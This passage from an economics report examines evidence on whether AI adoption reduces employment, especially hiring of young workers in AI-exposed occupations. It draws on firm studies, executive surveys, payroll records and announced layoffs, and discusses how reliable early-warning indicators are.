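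Payrolls would grow more slowly rather than shrink, as at the Dutch firms that automated. The slowdown was largest at mid-sized companies, at 1.9 points. Large companies showed no clear change, which agrees with *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which reports no large-scale contraction in the headcounts of adopters up to 2025.

### AI in the decade before ChatGPT

Earlier AI was mostly predictive software, such as programs that recommend products or estimate loan risk, and firms needed specialists to build it. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, a 2024 study by Tania Babina and three co-authors used résumés and job ads to identify US firms that invested in such specialists in the 2010s. Those firms grew faster in sales, employment and innovation.

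Another study, by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, looked at tasks within firms between 2010 and 2023. Demand fell for work that AI could do, but the firms became more productive and added people elsewhere, so total headcount changed little. A firm can therefore grow while it cuts the jobs most exposed to AI.

The growth that followed AI investment in the 2010s is not a reliable guide to what will follow it now, because the relationship may have changed. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) again measured AI investment by the number of employees with AI skills. They found that it was associated with higher productivity in recent years but not over the previous decade. They attribute the gains to organization capital, the lasting knowledge a firm builds up about how to do its own work. When productivity rises, employment holds up only if sales rise as well.

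### Why the results differ

| Study | What marks a firm as an AI user | Comparison group | Result at AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | Heavy spending per employee | Firms that bought AI later | Headcount and entry-level staff up |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | A job ad for AI integration | Firms with no such ad | Juniors down, seniors still rising |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbots | Workplaces that don't | No difference |
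| Rice and Guerrini | AI use described to investors | Similar listed companies | Slower employment growth |

The sharpest conflict is over junior workers. Kharazian and colleagues found a 12 percent rise in entry-level staff, while Hosseini and Lichtinger found a 9 percent fall. The worker data can't explain the difference, since both studies used Revelio's records and counted the same two lowest seniority levels. But the firms differed greatly in size. Kharazian and colleagues' heavy spenders averaged 27 employees, while Hosseini and Lichtinger's firms with AI job ads averaged 546. The light spenders in the payments data averaged 193 employees, which is proportionally closer to the second group, and their share of entry-level staff also fell after adoption.

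Total headcount can also hide a fall in junior jobs. The average adopter in the job-ad study had about 226 junior and 321 senior employees. If it cut juniors by 9 percent, it would lose about 20 people, and a 6 percent rise in senior staff would roughly offset that loss. A forecast of the firm's total employment would therefore miss the drop in openings for graduates seeking a first job.

Selection can bias the estimates in either direction. Growing startups buy AI, which makes it look good for jobs, while a company whose sales are falling may turn to AI to save money and tell its investors so, which makes it look bad for jobs. As with robot buyers, matching companies on past growth removes only part of the problem. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, who used European robot figures, Hampole and colleagues therefore used an instrument. It was based on the universities from which firms had historically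 recruited, some of which later trained more AI specialists than others.

None of these studies counts jobs lost at competitors, and as with robots, such losses can make the adopters' growth look larger than it is. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that this can't matter much in Denmark so far, because an employer whose own staffing hasn't changed is unlikely to have taken much business from competitors. That reasoning doesn't apply to the American firms in the payments data, because they did grow.

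The AI studies may also cover too short a period to show the full effect. The Danish data cover two years after ChatGPT's release, the job-ad study covers a little more, and the payments data run to early 2026. In the studies of Dutch firms that paid for automation, workers' losses were still growing after five years.

### What executives expect

Surveys of executives can pick up job cuts that firms are planning but haven't made. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69 percent of their firms used AI, and nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

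They also expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and productivity by 1.4 percent, which together imply about 0.6 percent fewer workers. The job forecast therefore depends on the output forecast. If AI raised output by 1.4 percent instead, these firms would need as many workers as before.

American executives expected a bigger cut, of 1.2 percent, while American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. According to AI News, British executives expected to make about two-thirds of the adjustment by hiring more slowly rather than by laying people off. Human resource executives have similarly told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that AI's effect shows up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

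*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta article, compares these expectations with spending. In March 2026, US firms reported spending $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026, counting software, hardware, training and technical support. A few firms account for much of the spending. More than half planned to spend no more than $200 per employee, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. The heavy spenders in Ramp's records, at about $400 a year, were far below that top tenth.

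Surveyed firms expected AI to reduce their hiring of workers without college degrees by 1.1 percent over the next 12 months, and of graduates by 0.8 percent. Firms in professional and business services planned to spend the most on AI, at $3,470 per employee, and expected it to reduce their hiring of workers without degrees by 1.8 percent. Higher planned spending went with a larger expected reduction in hiring in this case, but this is only one sector.

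A 1.2 percent cut to the roughly 135 million private-sector jobs in the United States over three years comes to 1.6 million jobs, or about 45,000 a month. The survey of chief financial officers implied 42,000 a month for 2026. Barrero and colleagues think their own figure is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out firms that don't exist yet and the extra spending that higher productivity makes possible.

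De Lima, Johnston and Malin report a net balance from an S&P Global business survey. The balance is the percentage of firms that added staff because of AI minus the percentage that cut staff because of it, so a firm that cut one person counts as much as a firm that cut a thousand. The balance was −5 for the past year, and firms forecast −2 for the next. Large firms forecast −13 and small firms +3. Since large firms employ more people each, the overall balance probably understates the expected effect on jobs.

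The same report suggests that AI did not cause every cut. Of the companies in the S&P Global 1200 index, 83 percent had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, far more than the small net balance that firms attributed to AI could explain.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

No published study appears to have checked firms' forecasts of AI job cuts against what happened. The chief financial officers' past forecasts of sales and wages were close to the results recorded in the accounts, but accounts don't record how many jobs AI removed. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees predicts that AI will remove 12 jobs, and three years later it has 1,020 employees. The forecast was right if the company would have had 1,032 without AI, and nobody knows whether it would have. The economist Till von Wachter told Fortune (2026) that it has been "notoriously hard" to pin down how much AI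 is responsible even for the layoffs that have already happened.

The partial checks available are not encouraging. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey in which 78 percent of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. In their own data, which run to March 2025, fewer junior workers left firms that adopted AI than the comparison with non-adopters implied, and the decline in junior employment came from reduced hiring. The managers were right that there would be less work for juniors but wrong about how it would happen. Anyone who had used their answers to predict a wave of layoffs would have raised a false alarm, and should have been tracking hiring instead.

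S&P Global's earlier report described AI's effect on jobs as neutral to slightly positive. A year later, firms looking back reported a negative effect. Different firms may have answered each time, so the reversal isn't a clean test, but anyone who assumed the earlier result would continue would have got the direction wrong.

Researchers could also test the forecasts by checking whether headcount later grew more slowly at firms that predicted larger cuts than at similar firms that predicted none. The Atlanta Fed surveys firms repeatedly, so it could link each firm's answer to its later headcount. Slower growth at the firms that predicted cuts still wouldn't prove that AI caused it, because an executive's forecast is partly a plan. An executive who expects to need fewer clerks may stop hiring them, whether or not the AI works well.

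## Is hiring diverging in the jobs that AI can do, and is AI the cause?

Many executives expect to adjust to AI by hiring less, and it is easier to observe hiring than to check a forecast. Since late 2022, young Americans' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen well behind their employment in other jobs. But part of the decline has causes other than AI, and most of it came before the biggest increases in AI spending.

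### Two gaps to look for

A hypothetical insurer has 400 claims clerks, whose work AI can largely do, and 600 sales agents and building inspectors, whose work it mostly can't. In one year 60 clerks leave and the insurer replaces only 20, while it keeps all 600 other jobs filled. This is an exposure gap, meaning that hiring in the jobs exposed to AI has fallen behind hiring in the others. In the same year the insurer handles 10 percent more claims and spends more on software, yet its staff shrinks from 1,000 to 960. This is a growth gap, meaning that the insurer's hiring has fallen behind its output and investment.

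Either gap can appear alone. If the insurer had cut every kind of job by 4 percent, it would have a growth gap but no exposure gap, and it might only be undoing an earlier hiring spree. If claims had stayed level and it had hired 40 extra inspectors, it would have an exposure gap but no growth gap. Automation is a better explanation when a firm has both.

Nearly all the evidence concerns exposure gaps. The most detailed records come from ADP, a payroll company that removes firms' names before sharing the data, so researchers can't match a firm's hiring to its sales or AI spending. Studies of firms that adopted AI come closer to testing for a growth gap, but their results conflict.

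### Why hiring falls before layoffs rise

Employers usually freeze hiring before they lay people off, because a freeze costs less and is easier to reverse if the AI works less well than expected. The effect appears first among young workers, because most of them are recent hires.

Suppose an occupation employs 400 people aged 22 to 25, with 100 at each age. Every year 100 of them turn 26 and leave the group, and firms hire 100 new 22-year-olds. If firms start hiring only 80 a year, the group shrinks to 380 after one year and 320 after four. It is then 20 percent smaller, although nobody has lost a job and the number of workers in their forties hasn't changed.

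In this example, the group shrinks for four years after a single cut in hiring, and then stops shrinking. So a steady fall in young workers' employment doesn't necessarily mean that hiring is still falling.

### What the payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms that use ADP and together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, based on ratings of how exposed each task is to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore have 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022).

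By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. An earlier version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported 16 percent, but that figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so it can't be compared directly with the 19 percent.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now update the results every month. Their sample has 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. Each exposure group contains a fifth of the occupations, but the most exposed group has 38.3 percent of the jobs and the least exposed has 6.4 percent. The table combines growth rates from the lab's first report with later figures from ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*.

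| Workers and period | Least exposed jobs | Most exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22-25, yearly rate, November 2022 to April 2026 | +2.0% | −3.8% |
| All ages, yearly rate, same period | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Aged 22-25, year to July 2026 | 0% | −3.0% |
| Aged 26-30, year to July 2026 | +1.8% | −2.1% |
| All ages, year to July 2026 | +1.1% | +0.1% |

Among the youngest workers, the gap between exposed and other jobs widened by an average of 5.8 points a year, but by only 3 points in the year to July. The gap had become larger among people aged 26 to 30, possibly because people whom firms didn't hire at 23 are now missing from the older group. Single months are noisy, however. The yearly fall for exposed workers aged 22 to 25 was 4.3 percent in June, according to Richardson, and 3 percent in July.

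The October update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that young women's employment fell over the past year by 5.4 percent in the jobs most exposed to AI and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed. Young men's employment fell by 3.1 percent in the most exposed jobs and rose by 1.1 percent in the least exposed. Exposure to AI therefore can't explain most of the recent decline for young women, because their employment also fell in jobs that AI can hardly do.

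The shortfall of young workers in the most exposed jobs comes from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 for workers of all ages. Departure rates fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed jobs as for those in the least exposed jobs, so layoffs can't explain the shortfall. Hiring rates for the two groups diverged after 2022. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

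### Does the way people use AI matter?

If AI is the cause, jobs should disappear where AI does the work and hold up where it helps people do it. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a whole task or works on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by their share of each kind. A share of handed-over tasks one standard deviation higher was associated with employment growth about 10 points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the gap shrank steadily with age. The share of tasks done with Claude had no clear link to young workers' employment, but a higher share was associated with employment growth about 2.4 points higher among people aged 41 to 49.

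This is better evidence that AI is the cause than a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs, because there is no obvious reason for the effects of rising interest rates or remote work to follow the same division. It is still a correlation, and it describes the users of one company's product. The tasks that people readily hand to Claude may also be ones that firms were already sending abroad or dropping.

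Differences among states fit the same pattern. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least where they use it least. But the usage figures date from February 2026, after most of the decline, and the states with the heaviest use may be those with many technology firms.

### Job ads and online profiles

Revelio Labs applied the payroll study's method to its records of online profiles. By August 2026 it found a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations, as Esposito and Zhang report, and 7 percent for workers of all ages. The agreement between the two studies makes it unlikely that ADP's choice of clients produced the whole pattern. It doesn't help identify the cause, because both comparisons would also reflect anything else that affected exposed occupations.

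Employers also advertise less for these jobs. Revelio counted 29 percent fewer ads for the most exposed occupations than for the least exposed, relative to late 2022. Another study that Esposito and Zhang describe covered nearly all US job ads from 2019 to March 2025. Ads for routine roles that AI could automate fell 13 percent after ChatGPT's release, and ads for analytical, technical and creative roles rose 20 percent. Smith (2026), in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, reports these signs in Texas, where two-thirds of surveyed firms used AI in May 2026, up from 40 percent two years before.

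Job ads appear before hires, so they should give the earliest notice, but they are an imperfect guide to hiring. Firms also recruit through referrals and internal moves. And because AI makes ads easier to write, employers may post more jobs that they don't seriously intend to fill.

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) also separates occupations' exposure to AI from firms' adoption of it. Employment is growing more slowly in the most exposed occupations, yet firms that have adopted AI are adding staff faster than firms that haven't. Exposed jobs can therefore fall behind while the firms using AI expand, and Ramp's payment records showed a similar pattern.

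### What else could have caused the gap?

Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. They need more schooling, are easier to do from home and are more common in industries that hired heavily after the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed occupations after allowing for each of several such differences. The table shows the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026.

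| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates were the first rival explanation, and Google economists proposed it as soon as the original study appeared, according to Fortune (2026). The Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. But the jobs that suffer most from high rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, so allowing for rates does not change the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, the measure of how sensitive jobs are to rates is based on rate changes before 2020, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software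 and other office work.

The less generous tax treatment of software development from 2022 to 2024 could also have held back hiring of programmers. But it can't explain much of the gap, because the results are similar when computer occupations or technology firms are excluded, and the gap has kept growing since Congress restored the deduction.

Remote work is a harder explanation to dismiss. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) found that juniors' share of new hires fell in AI-exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work could account for the decline. New graduates are harder to train over video calls, so firms with remote teams may prefer experienced staff. In the payroll data, however, controlling for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work removes less than a sixth of the gap. AI-exposed jobs also did worse among occupations that can't be done from home, such as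 bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The disagreement probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job ads and defined juniors by role instead of age.

Education makes the most difference. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, leaving it only marginally distinguishable from zero. In a larger set of firms with a shorter history, the gap falls from 19.3 points to 5.9, with a standard error of 7.5. Something other than AI, such as lost learning during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, the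 most exposed jobs still shrank while the least exposed grew, so a decline in the quality of graduates can't fully explain the gap.

Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argues that young people are struggling simply because firms are neither hiring nor firing. Such a market would hurt people who start work at 22 or later more than people who start at 18, and exposed jobs have more of these later starters. But the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that the gap is not going away, whatever its cause.

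### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI did unusually well in the pandemic, when office workers could work from home and waiters couldn't. Relative to employment in the least exposed jobs, it rose by about 13 points from its 2018-19 level to a peak in mid-2020, then fell back to that level by November 2022. Since then it has fallen by another 17 points.

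Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the boom were just unwinding, the decline should have stopped once it reached the old level. That is a fair reason to doubt that the pandemic explains everything. But the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived, which makes it harder to attribute to AI. The first 13 points took about two and a half years, or a little over 5 points a year, and the next 17 took about three and a half years, or a little under 5 points a year.

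L. C. Tucker (2026), at the Census Bureau, found the same early start in government records of hiring by state and industry. Early-career hiring fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, but some of the trend may predate the release once the comparison allows for other differences. According to the Stanford dashboard's notes, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and other factors probably drove the earlier declines.

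Comparing jobs within the same firm helps because it removes the effect of a drop in sales that hits all the firm's jobs equally. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this, young workers' employment in exposed jobs still fell relative to other jobs, but the precision of the estimates varied with the sample, and the estimates changed when the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations. They conclude that their results describe a pattern and don't estimate AI's effect. AI probably explains part of the gap since 2024, but based on these estimates, that part could be anywhere from almost none of the gap to most of it.

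### Why national figures show so little

The Budget Lab at Yale and a 2025 study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag both found no clear link between AI exposure and total employment. That doesn't contradict the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford sample, and about 57 percent of those were in the two most exposed groups:

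$$0.074\times 0.57\times 0.19\approx 0.008$$

A 19 percent shortfall in those jobs equals about 0.8 percent of all jobs. Spread over more than three and a half years, that is about 0.2 percent a year, the size of the average annual revision to the payroll survey.

A more serious problem is that official data show a much smaller gap among young workers. The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey of households, covers people at every kind of employer. It shows the most exposed jobs falling behind by 2.2 points among the youngest workers from 2022 to 2024, though the true figure could be zero. The ADP records show a gap of 13.2 points over the same period.

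| Industries | Gap in ADP records | Gap in the Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |

The two sources agree about offices but disagree about schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows young people gaining exposed jobs. Some graduates whom banks no longer hire may have taken administrative jobs at hospitals, in which case the fall at ADP's clients overstates the national loss. The ADP sample also misses jobs at new firms, because it follows only firms that existed throughout the period. The survey's figures are affected by a change in how the Census Bureau accounted for immigration in 2024. Counting respondents without the new weights roughly doubles the overall gap, to 4.7 points.

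Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis (2026) found that sectors more exposed to AI gained employment through 2024. Sector totals include experienced workers, whose jobs held up, and any jobs created when cheaper work brings in more business. An accounting firm that took on more clients could employ fewer trainees and still grow if it hired enough mid-level staff.

Esposito and Zhang also tested whether the most exposed of their 72 industries had lost more jobs at existing workplaces by the first quarter of 2026. The average loss was 13.6 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average. That 1.1-point difference has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4.8 points more job loss to 2.6 points less.

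The result doesn't fit the sudden case in Esposito and Zhang's model, but it is consistent with both the slow case and no effect. Even the entire shortfall among young workers at ADP's clients, 0.8 percent of jobs, would be too small for this test to detect.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and groups them by the reason the employer gives. It has listed AI as a separate reason since May 2023. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, gives the totals up to 2025, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives this year's.

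| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 2023 | 4,247 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

In November, employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts, 28 percent of the total, up from about 1,300 in October. The jump mostly reflects a few large announcements, and technology firms made up a smaller share of these than before. Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 through automation, and the insurer Allstate also plans to shrink its workforce.

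There are good reasons to distrust the causes employers give for job cuts. Like the big technology companies, other employers may find it more flattering to blame AI than their own mistakes. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that total announced job cuts from January to November were 41 percent lower than a year earlier. That implies cuts not blamed on AI fell by about half, from roughly 1.1 million to 540,000. The unusually high 2025 total helps explain the fall, but some employers may also have blamed AI for cuts they would have called restructuring a year earlier.

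Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a useful test from Challenger and the job-market data company Lightcast: a layoff plan must name the work AI changes. Outsiders can check a company's statement about which invoices or phone calls its software now handles, but not a mention of "AI efficiencies."

The count also misses jobs that disappear when employers don't replace people who leave, which seems to be how most of the adjustment happens. The insurer that replaced only 20 of its 60 departing clerks would announce nothing, so it would not be counted. Cuts blamed on AI averaged about 13,000 a month this year, compared with 5.2 million separations of all kinds in October.

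### Which figures moved first?

| Series | What it showed | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, exposed workers aged 22-25 | Yearly declines from October 2023 | August 2025, now monthly |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | More than quadrupled in 2025 | Within days of each month's end |
| American Community Survey | No clear gap by 2024 | Once a year |
| Job losses by industry | No clear gap by March 2026 | October 2026 |

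Payroll records showed the change before any official series did, but nobody could use them at the time. Young people's employment in exposed jobs had been falling year on year for almost two years before the first study appeared. Monthly updates have since shortened the delay. ADP published June's figures by 22 July, months ahead of the official occupational survey, which doesn't break jobs down by age. The goal, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), is to spot such changes before they are visible in total employment. It is too early to tell whether the payroll records gave an early warning or a false alarm, because no official national series clearly shows the gap yet.

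Announced layoffs came later than the fall in hiring. Employers blamed AI for only 12,742 cuts in 2024, when young workers in AI-exposed jobs had already been losing ground for a year. The monthly count of announced cuts comes out only slightly before the payroll report. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, published November's total of 75,321 on 3 December, a day before BLS reported a loss of 6,000 payroll jobs. Both figures indicate job losses, but many of the announced cuts won't have happened yet. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also reports that unemployment fell to 4 percent, which is hard to reconcile with large numbers of displaced workers.

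Investment didn't move before hiring did. By Esposito and Zhang's figures, private U.S. investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025, and data-center spending has risen fastest since then. But the shortfall among young workers had already reached 15 percent by July 2025, compared with 19 percent now. Firms' use of AI was also too limited at the start to explain much. In September 2023, a month before the run of yearly declines began, only 3.7 percent of employers used AI to produce goods or services.

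Workers adopted generative AI before their employers did. By mid-2024, a third of employed adults used it for their jobs, often with tools that were free or cheap. If that use reduced the need for junior workers, it did so without any investment that outsiders could observe. If managers instead stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, the early signal was a drop in hiring that preceded the spending.

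## How reliable would a warning built from these signals be?

Hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI weakened before most of the AI spending, but that timing alone does not make it a reliable signal. Job losses must follow a reliable signal more often than they occur without it, and the signal must appear early enough to be useful. Forecasters check this by comparing an indicator with past events, and almost nobody has done so for signals of AI job losses.

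### How forecasters test an indicator

Testing the indicator requires deciding beforehand when it raises an alarm, which event should follow, and how soon. An alarm is a hit if the event follows within that time and false if it doesn't. An event with no alarm before it is a miss.

The yield curve, which compares interest rates on government debt of different lengths, has one of the best-known records of predicting recessions. Ten-year Treasury bonds usually pay more than three-month bills. When the bills pay more, the curve is inverted, typically because the Federal Reserve has raised short-term rates and investors expect it to cut them as the economy weakens. The curve inverted about five to 16 months before each of the eight US recessions since 1969. It gave a false alarm in 1966 and another in late 2022, when it inverted for about two years and no recession began in that time.

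Eight hits, two false alarms and no misses is a good record, but economists noticed the pattern only after several of those recessions. Campbell Harvey described it in a 1986 dissertation, so the inversions since then are a fairer test. They produced four hits and one false alarm. One of the hits was the 2020 recession, but bond investors in 2019 could not have foreseen the pandemic that caused it.

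Bond yields also have the advantage of never being revised. Payroll figures for the year to March 2025 overstated job growth until the benchmark revision, so an indicator that pointed to weak hiring that year would have looked wrong at the time but would look right today. A fair test has to use the figures as first published.

The rule for identifying a spike can also depend on later data. Suppose a Dutch firm spends 0.5 percent of its other costs on automation services for three years, then 1.5 percent for four years. Compared with the earlier years, the fourth would count as an automation spike, since spending has tripled. Bessen and colleagues would not count it, because they compared each year with the average of all the others, which here is 1 percent. A rule applied as the data arrived would therefore flag some firms where their study found no spike, and nobody knows whether long-serving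 workers lose income at those firms.

Language models make this problem worse. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), which tests how well these models predict employment, notes that evaluations often ignore chronological order. If a model was trained on text from 2025, that text may already contain the answer to a question about employment in 2024.

### How much a weak signal changes the odds for one firm

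Suppose 20 percent of firms will cut staff sharply in the next few years. A signal, such as a jump in software spending, appears at 30 percent of those firms and at 20 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 firms:

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will cut staff sharply | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Will not | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The chance that a firm with the signal will cut staff is

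$$\frac{0.2\times 0.3}{0.2\times 0.3+0.8\times 0.2}=\frac{60}{220}\approx 27\%$$

A firm's chance of cutting jobs is 20 percent before the signal is taken into account, 27 percent if the firm shows the signal and 18 percent if it doesn't. The signal is real, since it is 1.5 times as common at firms that will cut jobs as at the others, but 160 of the 220 alarms are false and 140 of the 200 cuts come without one. For the signal to raise the chance to 50 percent, it would have to be four times as common at firms that will cut jobs as at the others.

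Even a weak signal can be worth acting on if the action is cheap. Suppose a state agency can visit a firm for $10,000, and each visit to a firm that is about to cut staff saves $50,000 in benefits. Visiting 220 firms at random would cost $2.2 million and save the same amount. Visiting 220 firms with the signal would save $3 million for the same cost. If each visit cost $20,000, visiting the firms with the signal would cost $4.4 million, more than it would save.

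Combining signals helps only if they are independent. If two signals of this strength were independent, both would appear at 18 of the 200 firms that will cut jobs and 32 of the 800 that won't, and the chance that a firm showing both will cut would rise to 36 percent. But a firm that automates its billing may pay a specialist, buy software and advertise for AI staff as parts of one project, so seeing all three signals may be little more informative than seeing one. Even if the signals were independent, requiring both would miss 182 of the 200 firms that will cut.

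The Dutch automation spikes are about as weak a guide as the signal in the hypothetical case. In the fifth year, long-serving workers at automating firms were 42 percent more likely to leave than those at firms that automated later, while in the hypothetical case a sharp cut is about 50 percent more likely with the signal than without it. About 88 of every 125 departures from the automating firms would have happened anyway. Only about 5 percent of firms have a spike in a typical year, so if long-serving workers were spread evenly across firms, one year's spikes would add roughly two departures per 1,000 of these workers across the economy in the fifth year. Spikes do seem to contain information that other data lack, because Bessen and colleagues could not easily predict their timing from a firm's other characteristics.

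### Three jobless recoveries are only three events

Thousands of firms can help test a signal for individual firms. A signal for the whole economy has far fewer events to match, since the United States has had three jobless recoveries. Suppose someone tries 20 worthless indicators, each of which guesses right half the time. The number expected to match all three recoveries by luck is

$$20\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3=2.5$$

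The chance that at least one of them matches by luck is 93 percent. Anyone who searches enough investment series will almost certainly find one with a perfect record, which may mean nothing. It would take nine events to bring the expected number of lucky matches below 0.05. The three jobless recoveries began about nine years apart on average, so at that rate six more would take about half a century.

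A good indicator should also have given no warning before the eight ordinary recoveries between 1948 and 1982. These recoveries are a weaker test than their number suggests, because all eight came before the three jobless ones. Any series that rose steadily after the war, such as imports or spending on computers, would have been low before the ordinary recoveries and high before the jobless ones. The 2020 recovery breaks this pattern, because payrolls started rising the month after the recession ended, but it was unusual in that firms were reopening after lockdowns.

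Testing many combinations creates the same problem with shorter series. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) compared discussion of language models on Reddit and in the news with job ads, hiring, job tenure and other outcomes in 13 occupational categories. It found that discussion predicted changes one to seven months ahead, the kind of lead a warning needs. But 13 categories, five outcomes and seven monthly delays make 455 combinations, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about 23 of them would look significant by chance. The finding needs a test on data from after the study.

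### The young-worker gap in earlier downturns

Government records go back far enough to show whether young people also fell behind in exposed jobs in earlier downturns. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count jobs by industry, state and age. They defined exposed industries as the fifth whose staff do the most work that language models could speed up, and kept the same industries for every period. The table shows their results for 21 states, converted to percentages.

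| Change in employment | 2001 downturn and aftermath | 2008-09 downturn and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22-24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22-24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35-44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35-44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' extra shortfall in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

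The last row shows how far young workers in exposed industries fell behind those in other industries, beyond any such gap among people aged 35 to 44. The figure is nearly the same in all three periods. Someone who treated it as a sign of generative AI would have raised an alarm in 2001 and again in 2008, before the technology existed.

The gap does separate upheaval from ordinary times. In 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that did not include the recession, the same calculation nearly always gave between −8 and +9 percent. The windows overlap, so they count as far fewer than 30 independent tests.

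Employment of workers aged 35 to 44 in exposed industries shrank in both earlier downturns but has lately been flat or growing, which may distinguish the recent period. A forecaster would do better to look for falling employment among young workers while employment among older workers in the same industries holds steady. However, the 2 percent gain is too imprecise to rule out zero, and Meng and Chen call their overall comparison of the components inconclusive.

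They also shuffled the exposure labels at random. When they shuffled only within broad sectors, about 12 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Something that affected whole sectors, such as finance or information, could therefore explain much of the gap.

Other evidence points to causes that came before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in unemployment insurance records, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022. On LinkedIn, graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. A warning in the spring of 2022 would have correctly identified trouble in these jobs, but AI might not have been the cause.

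Meng and Chen's figures also give a rough lead time. In the household survey, the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2 percent from November 2022 to June 2025, which could easily be zero, and 12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. The yearly declines in ADP's payroll records began in October 2023, 21 months before that second period, but outsiders first saw them in August 2025. The Census Bureau's count for late 2025 came out in 2026, several months after the payroll study was published. This lead is over official figures on the same young workers. No fall in total employment that anyone can trace to AI has yet followed either series.

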